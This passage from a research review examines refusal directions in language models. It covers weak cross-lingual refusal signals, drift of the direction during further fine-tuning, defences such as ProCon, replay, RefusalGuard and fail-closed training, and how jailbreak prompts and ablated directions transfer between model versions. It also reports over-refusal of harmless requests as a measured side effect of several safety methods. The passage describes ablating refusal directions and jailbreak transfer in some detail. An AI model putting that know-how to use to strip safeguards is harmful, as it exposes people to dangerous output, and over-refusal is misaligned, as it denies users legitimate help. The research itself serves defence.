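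*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trains a separate probe in each of 18 languages, which avoids the problem of transferring one between languages. Each harmful request was matched with a harmless one of the same length and structure. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests well (an AUROC of at least 0.85) in languages with moderate resources, such as Turkish and Hindi, including under conditions where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the late layers. Silhouette scores were also lower in languages with fewer resources, and Guaraní's were near zero or negative in every layer.

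A weak signal therefore seems to be the main problem in languages that the models handle moderately well. In the least-resourced languages, the models may no longer represent harm clearly in the relevant layers. Yoruba seems to be near the boundary, because which explanation fits depends on how closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones.

Oppong and colleagues found that a language's refusal vector can differ from the English one in direction and also be weaker. They report the share of the English vector that the other language's vector recovers, which equals the cosine between the two multiplied by the ratio of the other vector's length to the English one's. For Swahili in Llama, the recovered share was 27.3% and the cosine was 0.463, so the Swahili vector was only about 59% as long as the English one. For most other pairs of model and African language, the recovered share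 was below 10% because the cosines, as mentioned earlier, were near zero.

Silhouette scores are of limited help in explaining these failures, because a language's score can differ widely between models. In Ivanova's model, the scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, which nearly matches the order of compliance. But in the smaller Qwen2.5 model that Wang and colleagues tested, Yoruba scored 0.29, higher than German.

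### Extracting a direction from rare refusals

A weak refusal signal explains why models comply with harmful requests, but it does not fully explain why directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik work so poorly in other languages, since a vector's length does not affect ablation. The extraction itself may have failed, because there are few refusals to learn from when a model almost never refuses.

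Ivanova repeated the filtering step that drops harmful prompts the model is unlikely to refuse. Ivanova does not report how many prompts remained, but there may have been far fewer than the usual 128. Aziz and colleagues list 260 harmful training prompts per language in their version of PolyRefuse. If Qwen2.5 14B refused training prompts as rarely as test prompts, only about 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. This estimate is rough because the filter uses the probability of the first word, not the judge's verdict on the whole answer.

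A small sample alone may not ruin a direction, though. In the English experiments with Gemma 2 9B described earlier, repeated samples of 32 refused and 32 answered prompts gave nearly identical directions. Poor-quality refusals may be a bigger problem than their small number. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones. With rates this close, subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels most of the refusal signal. Filtering only the harmful prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, recovers part of that signal but leaves refusals in the harmless group.

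The filter may also select the wrong replies. For Yoruba in Llama, its only refusal word is the English word "I". Llama's rare refusals of Yoruba prompts may therefore be mostly in English, and a direction extracted from them could partly represent a switch from Yoruba to English.

Using the same Yoruba prompts for each model, Wang and colleagues found that the Yoruba refusal direction transferred better in Gemma than in Qwen or Llama. Gemma also refuses harmful Yoruba requests more often than the other two. This fits the idea that a direction must be derived from enough real refusals to transfer well, but Gemma may instead, or in addition, understand Yoruba better.

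The choice of layer is another possible cause. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where its cosine with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. The closest match was at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. A direction from those layers might transfer better, but Ivanova did not test this.

### Language ability, translation and judge error

Some of the apparent failures may come from a model's poor command of the language more than from refusal directions. Native speakers who reviewed outputs for Oppong and colleagues found repetition, sudden changes of language and, in Qwen's Amharic, corrupted script. But Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so poor command of the language can't explain every case.

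Tokenisation may be one reason harm detection is weaker in some languages. Qwen2.5 7B splits text into word pieces, and Balani and Panda counted 1.07 pieces per English word in Mandarin translations and 8.19 in Telugu. Languages with more pieces tended to have worse harm detection, though Hindi had only a small loss despite its 5.34 pieces. With nine languages, they could not separate the effect of tokenisation from that of having little training data.

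Bad translations can also make a model look unsafe, because a garbled request may no longer be recognisably harmful. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, and was least confident about Bashkir, which also gave the worst direction. Balani and Panda provide some evidence that translation is not the main cause. They translated the prompts back into English and found almost the same translation quality for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

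Automatic judges add errors in both directions. On *PolyRefuse*'s Yoruba prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a 26% refusal rate for Qwen2.5 7B, while Aziz and colleagues, using a different judge, measured 43.5%. Aziz and colleagues' judge matched human judgments on 92.5% of 600 answers, and its mistakes more often overstated refusal. Ivanova's compliance rates, which come from WildGuard, include some harmless answers. For Belarusian, for example, the starting compliance rate was 0.24 but the attack success rate was only 0.16.

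Confused replies can also be mistaken for refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were real refusals, and 51.5% either deflected the request on language grounds or were failed output. Faruna found the same problem after adding the English refusal direction. In the 7 and 8 billion parameter models, most of the supposed refusals expressed uncertainty about the language. In Llama 3.1 70B, 92% of the supposed refusals checked in Yoruba and 84% of those checked in Igala were real, although only one person checked them.

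Model size also affects ordinary safety. When Krasnodębska and colleagues used requests written directly in Slovenian, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 33.7% of them and the 70B version to 7.4%. If a small model fails to refuse in some language, a larger one may still be reasonably safe in it.

### What three languages can establish

Ivanova's results show that Yoruba is not the only exception to universal transfer. They also show that a direction from a language with little training data can still transfer, since Belarusian has few resources and its direction worked well in English. They can't show why Bashkir and Tajik fail. This one model refused least often in those two languages, which also have the least data and are probably the ones it handles worst, so any of these three factors could explain the failure. Training the model to refuse harmful requests in Tajik and extracting the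 direction again could help separate them. If the new direction worked in English, the lack of refusals would be the likely cause.

In Yoruba, which has about 47 million native speakers, Qwen2.5 7B answers many harmful requests and also refuses about two in five harmless ones. Pushing the model towards refusal can make it refuse even more harmless requests. With the calibrated method of Aziz and colleagues, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful Yoruba requests, but refusals of harmless ones rose to 48.6%.

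Training in more languages may work better, but the evidence is mixed. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained the altered 70B model to refuse. Training on all 12 European languages left an average of 0.8% harmful answers in the six less-resourced ones, compared with 9.1% after training on English alone. In the 8B model, English training worked better, leaving 3.3% compared with 6.0% after multilingual training. The multilingual set was also 12 times larger than the English one, and none of its languages has as little data as Bashkir or Tajik.

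## How far does the direction move when a model is trained further?

Further training usually moves the refusal direction, and how far depends on the training data and objective. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral 7B on three ordinary tasks in a row, and the direction turned by about 43 degrees. When they also trained the model to match its original outputs on a few hundred safety examples, the direction turned by about 13 degrees. But the angle predicts safety poorly. In two versions of Mistral, the direction turned by 43 and 44 degrees, yet one version gave harmful answers to 70% of harmful requests and the other to 1%.

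### Measuring drift

To measure drift, researchers extract a direction from the original model, train the model further, and run the same prompts through each later checkpoint. They extract the direction again at the same layer and token position and compare it with the original vector r₀. For checkpoint k,

cos θ = (r₀ · r_k) / (‖r₀‖ ‖r_k‖)

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. Because the prompts stay the same, chance differences between prompt samples can't explain a change. A refusal mechanism that moved to another layer or position would, however, look like one that had weakened.

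The cosine also doesn't measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests remain along the original direction. In the two-number example, the original difference vector was (3, 4). Suppose training leaves this difference intact and adds an equally long vector at right angles to it, (−4, 3). The new vector is (−1, 7), and its cosine with the original is 0.71. If training instead halves the original difference to (1.5, 2) and adds (−2, 1.5), the new vector is (−0.5, 3.5), and the cosine is again 0.71. Yet that separation is unchanged in the first case and halved in the second.

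Multiplying the new vector's length by the cosine gives the gap that remains along the original direction, which is 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction during fine-tuning of the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. (They are a different group from Du, Li and colleagues, who compared base and chat models.) They trained LoRA adapters for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions and 10,000 general instructions, none of it meant to weaken safety. They repeatedly extracted the direction from every layer during training.

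The direction drifted throughout training in all three models. It changed most in the first epoch, which Du, Fan and colleagues attribute to large weight updates caused by a high initial loss. Drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was greater in the middle layers. The layers near the output drifted strongly in all three models.

The models also became much less safe, and Du, Fan and colleagues suspected that drift was one of the causes. To test this, they added a penalty called ProCon, short for projection constraint. For each token of a training answer and each layer, let z₀ be the activation's component along the original refusal direction before training, and z the same component during training. The total loss is

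L = L_CE + α · Σ |z − z₀|

where the sum runs over layers and answer tokens and is averaged over the training examples. L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the example answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

A mild penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) left the gains in reasoning intact. A strong one (α of 1 or 2) protected safety better but reduced those gains. Because most drift happens early, the group also tried a warm-up phase with the strong penalty before the usual ten epochs with no penalty. Another version added 1,000 safety examples to the training data.

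The table shows attack success, with accuracy on the reasoning task in brackets. Attack success is an average over two sets of direct harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round refusal). An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no known refusal phrase.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% (41.6%) | 5.7% (73.6%) | 18.9% (63.4%) |
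| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% (66.0%) | 71.3% (76.6%) | 69.1% (75.0%) |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% (66.2%) | 62.7% (76.4%) | 36.3% (74.8%) |
| Strong penalty during warm-up only | 20.5% (66.4%) | 37.9% (77.0%) | 33.5% (75.6%) |
| Warm-up penalty and safety examples | 12.9% (67.0%) | 9.2% (76.2%) | 17.6% (76.0%) |

The penalty made the models safer with almost no loss in reasoning ability, and it kept the direction's cosine similarity with the original closer to 1. The penalty also helped when Llama 2's training data included 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Attack success was 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.2% after fine-tuning with the warm-up penalty and safety examples.

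Du, Fan and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that drift causes the loss of safety. But the penalty also restricts training in general, since the warm-up phase by itself brought little improvement in reasoning. They don't report a control that applies the same penalty along a random direction. The Llama 3 result also fits their explanation less well, because the mild penalty reduced attack success by less than 9 percentage points.

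The safety examples account for part of the improvement in the best results. In Llama 2, they reduced attack success to 35.3% without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further to 12.9%. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the other two models. In Llama 3, a rival method called SWAT reached 11.0% with the same safety examples and no constraint on the refusal direction. SWAT shifts more of the learning onto parts of the network that are less important for safety.

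ProCon holds the activations' components along the old direction in place, but a newly extracted direction can still move. In the earlier example, ProCon would resist the change from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2) but would allow training to add (−4, 3). Without safety examples, it acts only on answers to harmless requests, so the activations on harmful requests could still change. The direction depends on both kinds of request, and the group gives a similar reason for adding the safety examples.

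The early phase seems to matter most, since keeping a light penalty after the warm-up made no consistent difference. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen, and the safety examples roughly halved both numbers. But the evaluation did not include harmless requests that sound harmful, so some of the improvement could come from models refusing too much.

### Three tasks in sequence

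A model in use may go through several updates, each building on the last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado imitated this by training chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Python code, German-language summarisation and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. For each task, they trained a LoRA adapter on 5,000 examples and merged it into the model before starting the next.

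Without any safety measure, every order of updates left both models less safe. Average attack success on HarmBench rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama. The effect of an update also depended heavily on the updates before it. Llama's attack success was 10.4% after training on science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when science questions came last.

The researchers then mixed 500 safety examples into the data for each task, a method known as replay. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, with helpful answers. The loss was

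L = CE_task + β · CE_replay + α · MSE_replay

The first CE term trains the model to reproduce the example answers for the task, and the second, the CE replay term, does the same for the safety examples. The MSE term trains the model to match the original model's logits (its raw scores for every possible next token) on the safety examples. Of the two safety terms, supervised replay uses only the CE replay term (β = 1, α = 0), distillation uses only the MSE term (β = 0, α = 1), and the combined method uses both.

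The next table gives results after all three tasks, averaged over three of the orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused, out of 500 from the public test set OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
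| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Combined | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Compared with the original Mistral, supervised replay cut attack success by 51.1 percentage points but raised over-refusal by 53.4. Distillation cut attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Distillation mostly reproduces the original model, including its faults. The original Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests, and the original Llama refused almost three quarters of the harmless ones.

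Llama's over-refusal was already too high to rise much, so XSTest gives a clearer comparison. On that benchmark, the original Llama refused 4.8% of the harmless requests, the version with supervised replay refused 24.9%, and the distilled version refused 4.5%. Performance on the three tasks was similar across methods, so task scores would not have revealed the difference.

The mix of safety examples also matters. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. The trade-off also occurs with SafeLoRA, which restricts the weight updates themselves. SafeLoRA reduced Llama's attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% compared with no replay, but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

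### Rotation and attack success

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted the refusal direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, at layer 16 in Mistral and layer 12 in Llama. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, so alarming vocabulary should contribute less to these directions than in studies that use ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts. The table gives the direction's length after the third task and its cosine with the original direction. The gap column is the length times the cosine, as a share of the original length. It is approximate because it uses averages over three task orders.

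| Model and training | Cosine with original | Length | Gap left along original direction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 2.89 | 100% | 52.1% |
| Mistral, no replay | 0.737 | 2.08 | 53% | 69.6% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.718 | 2.44 | 61% | 1.0% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 2.92 | 99% | 46.7% |
| Mistral, combined | 0.960 | 2.85 | 95% | 7.1% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 2.77 | 100% | 5.8% |
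| Llama, no replay | 0.891 | 2.43 | 78% | 38.3% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 0.827 | 2.51 | 75% | 1.2% |
| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 2.79 | 100% | 4.9% |
| Llama, combined | 0.992 | 2.76 | 99% | 1.4% |

In both models, supervised replay rotated the direction further than distillation did and led to lower attack success. The difference was larger in Mistral. But training without replay rotated Mistral's direction almost as far as supervised replay did and left the model less safe than before, so these results don't show that rotation makes a model safer. In Llama, training without replay preserved slightly more of the gap along the original direction than supervised replay did, but attack success was 38.3%, compared with 1.2% for supervised replay.

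Mistral after distillation and Mistral after combined training have directions with nearly the same cosine and length, yet attack success was 46.7% in one and 7.1% in the other. Someone who measured only the direction would have judged the two models about equally safe.

One possible reason is that difference-in-means discards whatever harmful and harmless requests have in common. In the two-number example, the average component along the refusal direction was 7 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. If training adds 3 to both, the averages become 10 and 5, and the difference-in-means vector stays the same, but more requests of both kinds exceed any fixed threshold for refusal. This would fit the combined version of Mistral, which refused many more harmful and harmless requests than the distilled version. Training could also lower the threshold for refusal in later layers without moving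 the direction at the layer where researchers measure it. Measuring each group's average at every checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

A rotated refusal direction is weak evidence that the model has become less safe. Training can change both what earlier layers write to the residual stream and how later layers read it, so that refusal works as before along a new direction. Training can also add a second refusal mechanism, which leaves the model less dependent on the first. Drift is still a good reason to test the model's behaviour again.

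### Refusals that survive ablation

After each task, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ablated the direction newly extracted from that checkpoint, using 60 held-out harmful prompts. They report the normalised effect, which is the share of refusals that the ablation removed.

| Model and training | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | Final refusal rate without ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
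| Mistral, no replay | 0.15 | −0.16 | −0.29 | 0.15 |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, combined | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Llama, no replay | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama, supervised replay | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Llama, distillation | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Llama, combined | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

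In the original models, ablation removed 42% of Mistral's refusals and 69% of Llama's. After Llama was trained on a single task with supervised replay, ablation removed only 3% of its refusals. By the end of training, this version of Llama refused nearly every prompt without ablation and about 94% with it. The result held when the researchers repeated one task order with three random seeds. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar contrast: ablation removed 15% of refusals after supervised replay and 59% after distillation.

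After supervised replay, Llama's direction still passed the readout test by separating the harmful and harmless prompts that the researchers had used to extract it, but it failed the intervention test. Refusal may now depend on another direction, on several directions together, or on a layer other than the twelfth. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test other layers or ablate several directions at once, and they say the result doesn't establish that refusal has become multi-dimensional.

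The negative values for Mistral without replay are less meaningful than they look because that model refused only about 9 of the 60 prompts. A value of −0.29 therefore corresponds to two or three extra refusals after ablation.

Neither Ruellan and Benavides-Prado nor Du, Fan and colleagues report ablating the original direction in a later checkpoint, which would test forward transfer directly. For Llama after distillation, this ablation would probably remove most refusals. The old and new directions have a cosine of 0.995, so by the 1 − c² calculation, ablating the old one would leave only about 1% of the new one, and ablating the new one removes 71% of refusals. After distillation, then, an old monitor probably remains useful and the model probably still depends on one direction.

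After supervised replay, ablating all of Llama's new direction hardly affects refusal. Judging by their cosine of 0.827, ablating the old direction would remove only about two thirds of the new one, so even this fairly high cosine gives no reason to expect the old direction to work.

### Tracking several dimensions

If refusal depends on a region with several dimensions, comparing single directions can exaggerate drift. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, instead compare whole subspaces. They describe the original model's refusal region, a cone of the kind Wollschläger and colleagues proposed, by k perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix B₀. They estimate a new matrix B_t after further training and compute

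drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*

The last term is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Here the singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, so the formula gives 1 minus the average cosine. With k = 1, it reduces to 1 minus the absolute cosine between two directions. With k = 2, the drift between two planes that share one axis but are otherwise perpendicular is 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If two checkpoints have the same refusal plane, the drift between them is 0.

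The measure does not capture which way the cone points within its subspace, so Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also track how harmful requests are spread along the original axes and how strongly they activate the original subspace.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B on only ten harmful examples. As training continued, harmful requests activated the original refusal subspace less, the subspace drifted, and attack success rose. They conclude that these geometric changes explain the loss of safety. However, almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with attack success, so the curves alone can't establish a cause. Training on harmful examples also teaches compliance directly, so drift would be expected to accompany lost safety there, whereas in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the extra examples taught refusal and drift accompanied greater safety.

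RefusalGuard, their proposed defence, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small edits to the activations. If h is an activation before an edit and h̃ the same activation after it, the method adds this penalty to the task loss:

L_geom = average of ‖B₀B₀ᵀ(h̃ − h)‖²

The expression inside the norm is the part of the edit that lies in the original refusal subspace. Edits in all other directions are not penalized. ProCon similarly anchors activations to the original model, but along one direction per layer.

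After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the ten harmful examples with ordinary LoRA, the attack success rate was between 69% and 75% on three test sets. With RefusalGuard, it was between 0.9% and 2.0%. In Gemma 2 9B, RefusalGuard reduced the rate from about 70% to at most 3%. Scores on other tasks were also lower with RefusalGuard. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy was 67.0% with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA.

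These figures show that the penalty can stop a model from learning to comply with harmful requests. They provide less evidence about whether RefusalGuard can keep a model safe while it learns something useful, because the training data taught only harmful compliance. The study also tested RepBend, which deliberately reorganises the model's representations of safe and unsafe behaviour and reduced Llama's attack success to between 10.5% and 14.5%. RefusalGuard did better, but RepBend's result is further evidence that a model can stay fairly safe without preserving its original geometry.

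### Training in several refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, deliberately change the geometry of refusal. They argue that current models are "fail-open" because losing one refusal direction is enough to make them comply. Their training aims to give the model several independent ways to refuse, so that it still refuses when some of them fail.

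The training runs for ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal in the current model and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while ablating every direction on the list, using

h' = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions. With one direction, this is the ordinary ablation formula. On harmless requests, they leave the activations alone and train the model to stay close to its original outputs.

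In Llama 3 8B, average success across six kinds of jailbreak fell from 10.9% to 0.5%, while compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 98% to 92%. Ablating all ten listed directions raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. In another version, trained with only the latest direction ablated in each round, ablating all ten raised attack success from 0% to 97%. Finding several refusal directions during training is therefore not enough to protect a model against ablation, because the model may still need some of them to refuse.

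Coalson and Hong also added each listed direction to the trained model while it answered harmless requests. Five of the ten lowered compliance below 80%, and three lowered it below 10%. This is a form of forward transfer by addition, because each direction came from an earlier round of the model. At least three directions could still produce refusal in the final model, although none of the ten was still necessary for it.

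The last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts, so the ten were not all working backups. Refusal survived the removal of all ten, so it must also rely on something outside their span. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't find.

In the further-trained model, ablating a newly extracted difference-in-means direction gave 0% attack success, but ablating a direction found by optimisation gave 17%. The same two tests gave 92% and 93% in the original Llama 3. So removing directions from an earlier stage can have almost no effect even when removing one fitted to the current model still has some effect.

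Like Coalson and Hong's model, the Llama model that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained with supervised replay still refuses after its main extracted direction is removed. Ordinary refusal examples may have accidentally produced some of the same redundancy, but confirming this would require ablating several directions in that model. Coalson and Hong's main experiments cover jailbreaks and ablation, and they leave open whether the extra refusal mechanisms would survive later fine-tuning on ordinary tasks.

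## Would an attack found on one version work on the next?

Many prompt attacks that work on one version of a model would probably still work on the next, though less reliably if the developer has repeated pretraining or changed the safety data. The most detailed evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which compared 150 small chat models. It did not test what happens when a developer trains a new version against a known attack.

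### Attacks on weights and attacks through prompts

Some attacks, such as ablating a refusal direction or fine-tuning on harmful examples, need access to a model's weights or activations. Prompt attacks, or jailbreaks, only require sending text to the model.

Whether an attack still works on the next version matters more for prompt attacks than for refusal directions. Anyone who can ablate an old refusal direction in a new model can also read that model's activations, so they can usually extract a new direction from a few hundred prompts. A model with public weights therefore gains little protection if the old direction stops working. An attacker limited to prompts has to search again by trial and error when an old prompt stops working. Whether attacks carry over also matters mostly for closed models, because the old version of a model stays available once its developer has published the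 weights.

Evidence about whether a prompt attack transfers doesn't settle whether ablation does, or vice versa. Two models can have equivalent refusal directions, so that ablation works on both, while the same prompt produces a strong refusal signal in one and a weak one in the other. The prompt attack would then work on only one of them. The reverse can also happen. In the earlier example of a rotated residual stream, every prompt gets the same answer from both models, but the old direction no longer fits.

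### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues started from base models with 1 billion parameters, which another group had released as DataDecide. The models cover 25 data recipes, each a choice of text sources and filtering, with three pretraining runs per recipe. The three runs use the same data but different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 chat models.

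They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts from public test sets, and used WildGuard to label refusals. From these labels, they calculated each model's non-refusal rate on each prompt. To compare two models, they computed the correlation between the models' rates across all the prompts.

The correlation measures whether the prompts that work better on one model also work better on the other. It does not depend on how easy each model is to break. If four prompts succeed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time on one model and 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on another, the correlation is 1.

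Rates based on 20 answers are noisy, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues correct for this with

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

where ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two lists, estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. For a typical pair of models from one pretraining run, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

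| | Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | New run on the same data | New run on different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of non-refusal rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Success of the first model's most effective tenth of prompts, relative to their success on that model | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
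| Chance that the other model reverses a 10 to 20 point lead of one attack template over another | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run mattered more than the data, although they had predicted that the data would matter at least as much. A new run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 data recipes.

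The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails to refuse overall. It accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the data recipe is 12% to 70%, and with a different automatic judge, the pretraining run accounted for more of the variance.

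All models tend to refuse the most blatant requests and comply under the strongest attacks, which raises the correlation between any two models. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts from HarmBench that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. They estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both estimates. The remaining correlation was 0.946 for models from the same run and 0.421 for models from different runs on the same data. Models from the same run therefore share weaknesses to particular combinations of template and request, not only to certain templates in general.

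This pattern is specific enough to identify a pretraining run. When Chang and colleagues matched each model to the most similar of 75 reference models, one from each run, they found the right run every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they found it 98% of the time on average.

The difference between runs also appeared in smaller models trained on one of the data recipes. With 150 million parameters, the correlation was 0.988 within a run and 0.784 between runs. With 300 million, the figures were 0.981 and 0.770. The difference did not shrink steadily with model size across the three sizes, although Chang and colleagues had expected it to. The smaller models also complied with most of the prompts, which leaves less room for them to differ.

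WildGuard often misclassifies refusals of jailbreak prompts as compliance. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8% across the 150 models, which Chang and colleagues revised to 27.8% after checking a sample of answers by hand. Such errors could make models from the same run look more similar than they are, because these models give nearly identical answers and WildGuard would mislabel them in the same way. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote them. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs, compared with 0.203 by WildGuard's labels on the same answers. The human figure has a wide interval, from 0.036 to 0.294, but it supports the main result.

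### Why the best attack changes while most attacks keep working

The prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run only about 7% less often, even though the most effective attack template often changed. Of the 91 templates, the top template remained the most effective in 67% of model pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data.

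Both can be true because several attacks may be almost equally good. Suppose three templates succeed 90%, 88% and 86% of the time on the old version, and 85%, 89% and 87% on the new one. The best template has changed, but the old best template's success rate has fallen by only 5 percentage points. The real templates have only 5 to 24 prompts each, so different results on a few prompts can reorder the top templates. Even among pairs that share a pretraining run, the top template changed in a third of cases.

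Larger leads are more stable. When one template beat another by more than 20 points on one model, the other template did better on a model from another run on the same data 8.9% of the time.

It is also rare for a single prompt to go from almost always working to almost never working. Among comparisons of models from different runs on the same data, only about 0.2% involved a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other. So most prompts that stop working reliably on a new version still work some of the time, and someone who can retry a prompt may need only one success.

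The 7% figure makes transfer look somewhat better than it is. As scored by WildGuard, an average prompt got past an average model 53% of the time. So even if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, the first model's best prompts would succeed on the second at least about 53% as often as on the first. The observed 93% is much higher, but it should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero. WildGuard's errors also affect the 93%, and Chang and colleagues don't report it with human labels.

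For a developer, the ranking matters as well as the average. After a new pretraining run, a team that retested only the old version's most effective attack would usually miss the new version's most effective one.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

A new seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training data, so either could explain why different runs have different weaknesses. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order.

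The chat models from these same-seed runs still differed, with an average correlation of 0.844. That is only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that data recipe and far below the 0.985 within one run. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training. In a separate test, the weights of same-seed runs differed after the first training step. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as a different-seed run's weights were.

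One more run shared only its initial weights with an existing run, and another shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing detectably changed the correlation, which was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. A developer who repeats pretraining with the old settings should therefore expect a partly new set of weaknesses. The new version has to start from the old base model's trained weights to keep the old pattern of weaknesses.

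### Moving a refusal direction between runs

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues tested whether runs with different weaknesses also have different refusal directions. They used 12 chat models from three pretraining runs that used the same data recipe. Before any intervention, the models failed to refuse 22% to 30% of plain harmful requests. Ablating each model's own refusal direction raised this to between 80% and 98%.

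At the same layer and token position, directions from models that shared a pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Between runs the average was −0.021, so the directions were almost perpendicular. The researchers then ablated borrowed directions and measured the relative rise:

relative rise = (rate with borrowed direction − rate before) / (rate with own direction − rate before)

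A value of 1 means that the borrowed direction removed refusals as well as the model's own.

| Direction ablated | Average relative rise over 12 models |
|---|---|
| From another model of the same pretraining run | 1.01 |
| From another run, unchanged | 0.00 |
| From another run, after a rotation | 0.90 |
| From another run, after a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.04 |

The rotation matches one model's activations to the other's as closely as possible on the same instructions. With it, the borrowed direction worked well in 11 of the 12 models. In the other model, the relative rise was 0.43, with the non-refusal rate rising from 29.5% to about 58%, compared with 95.3% for the model's own direction. The control with mismatched prompts shows that an arbitrary rotation would not have been enough.

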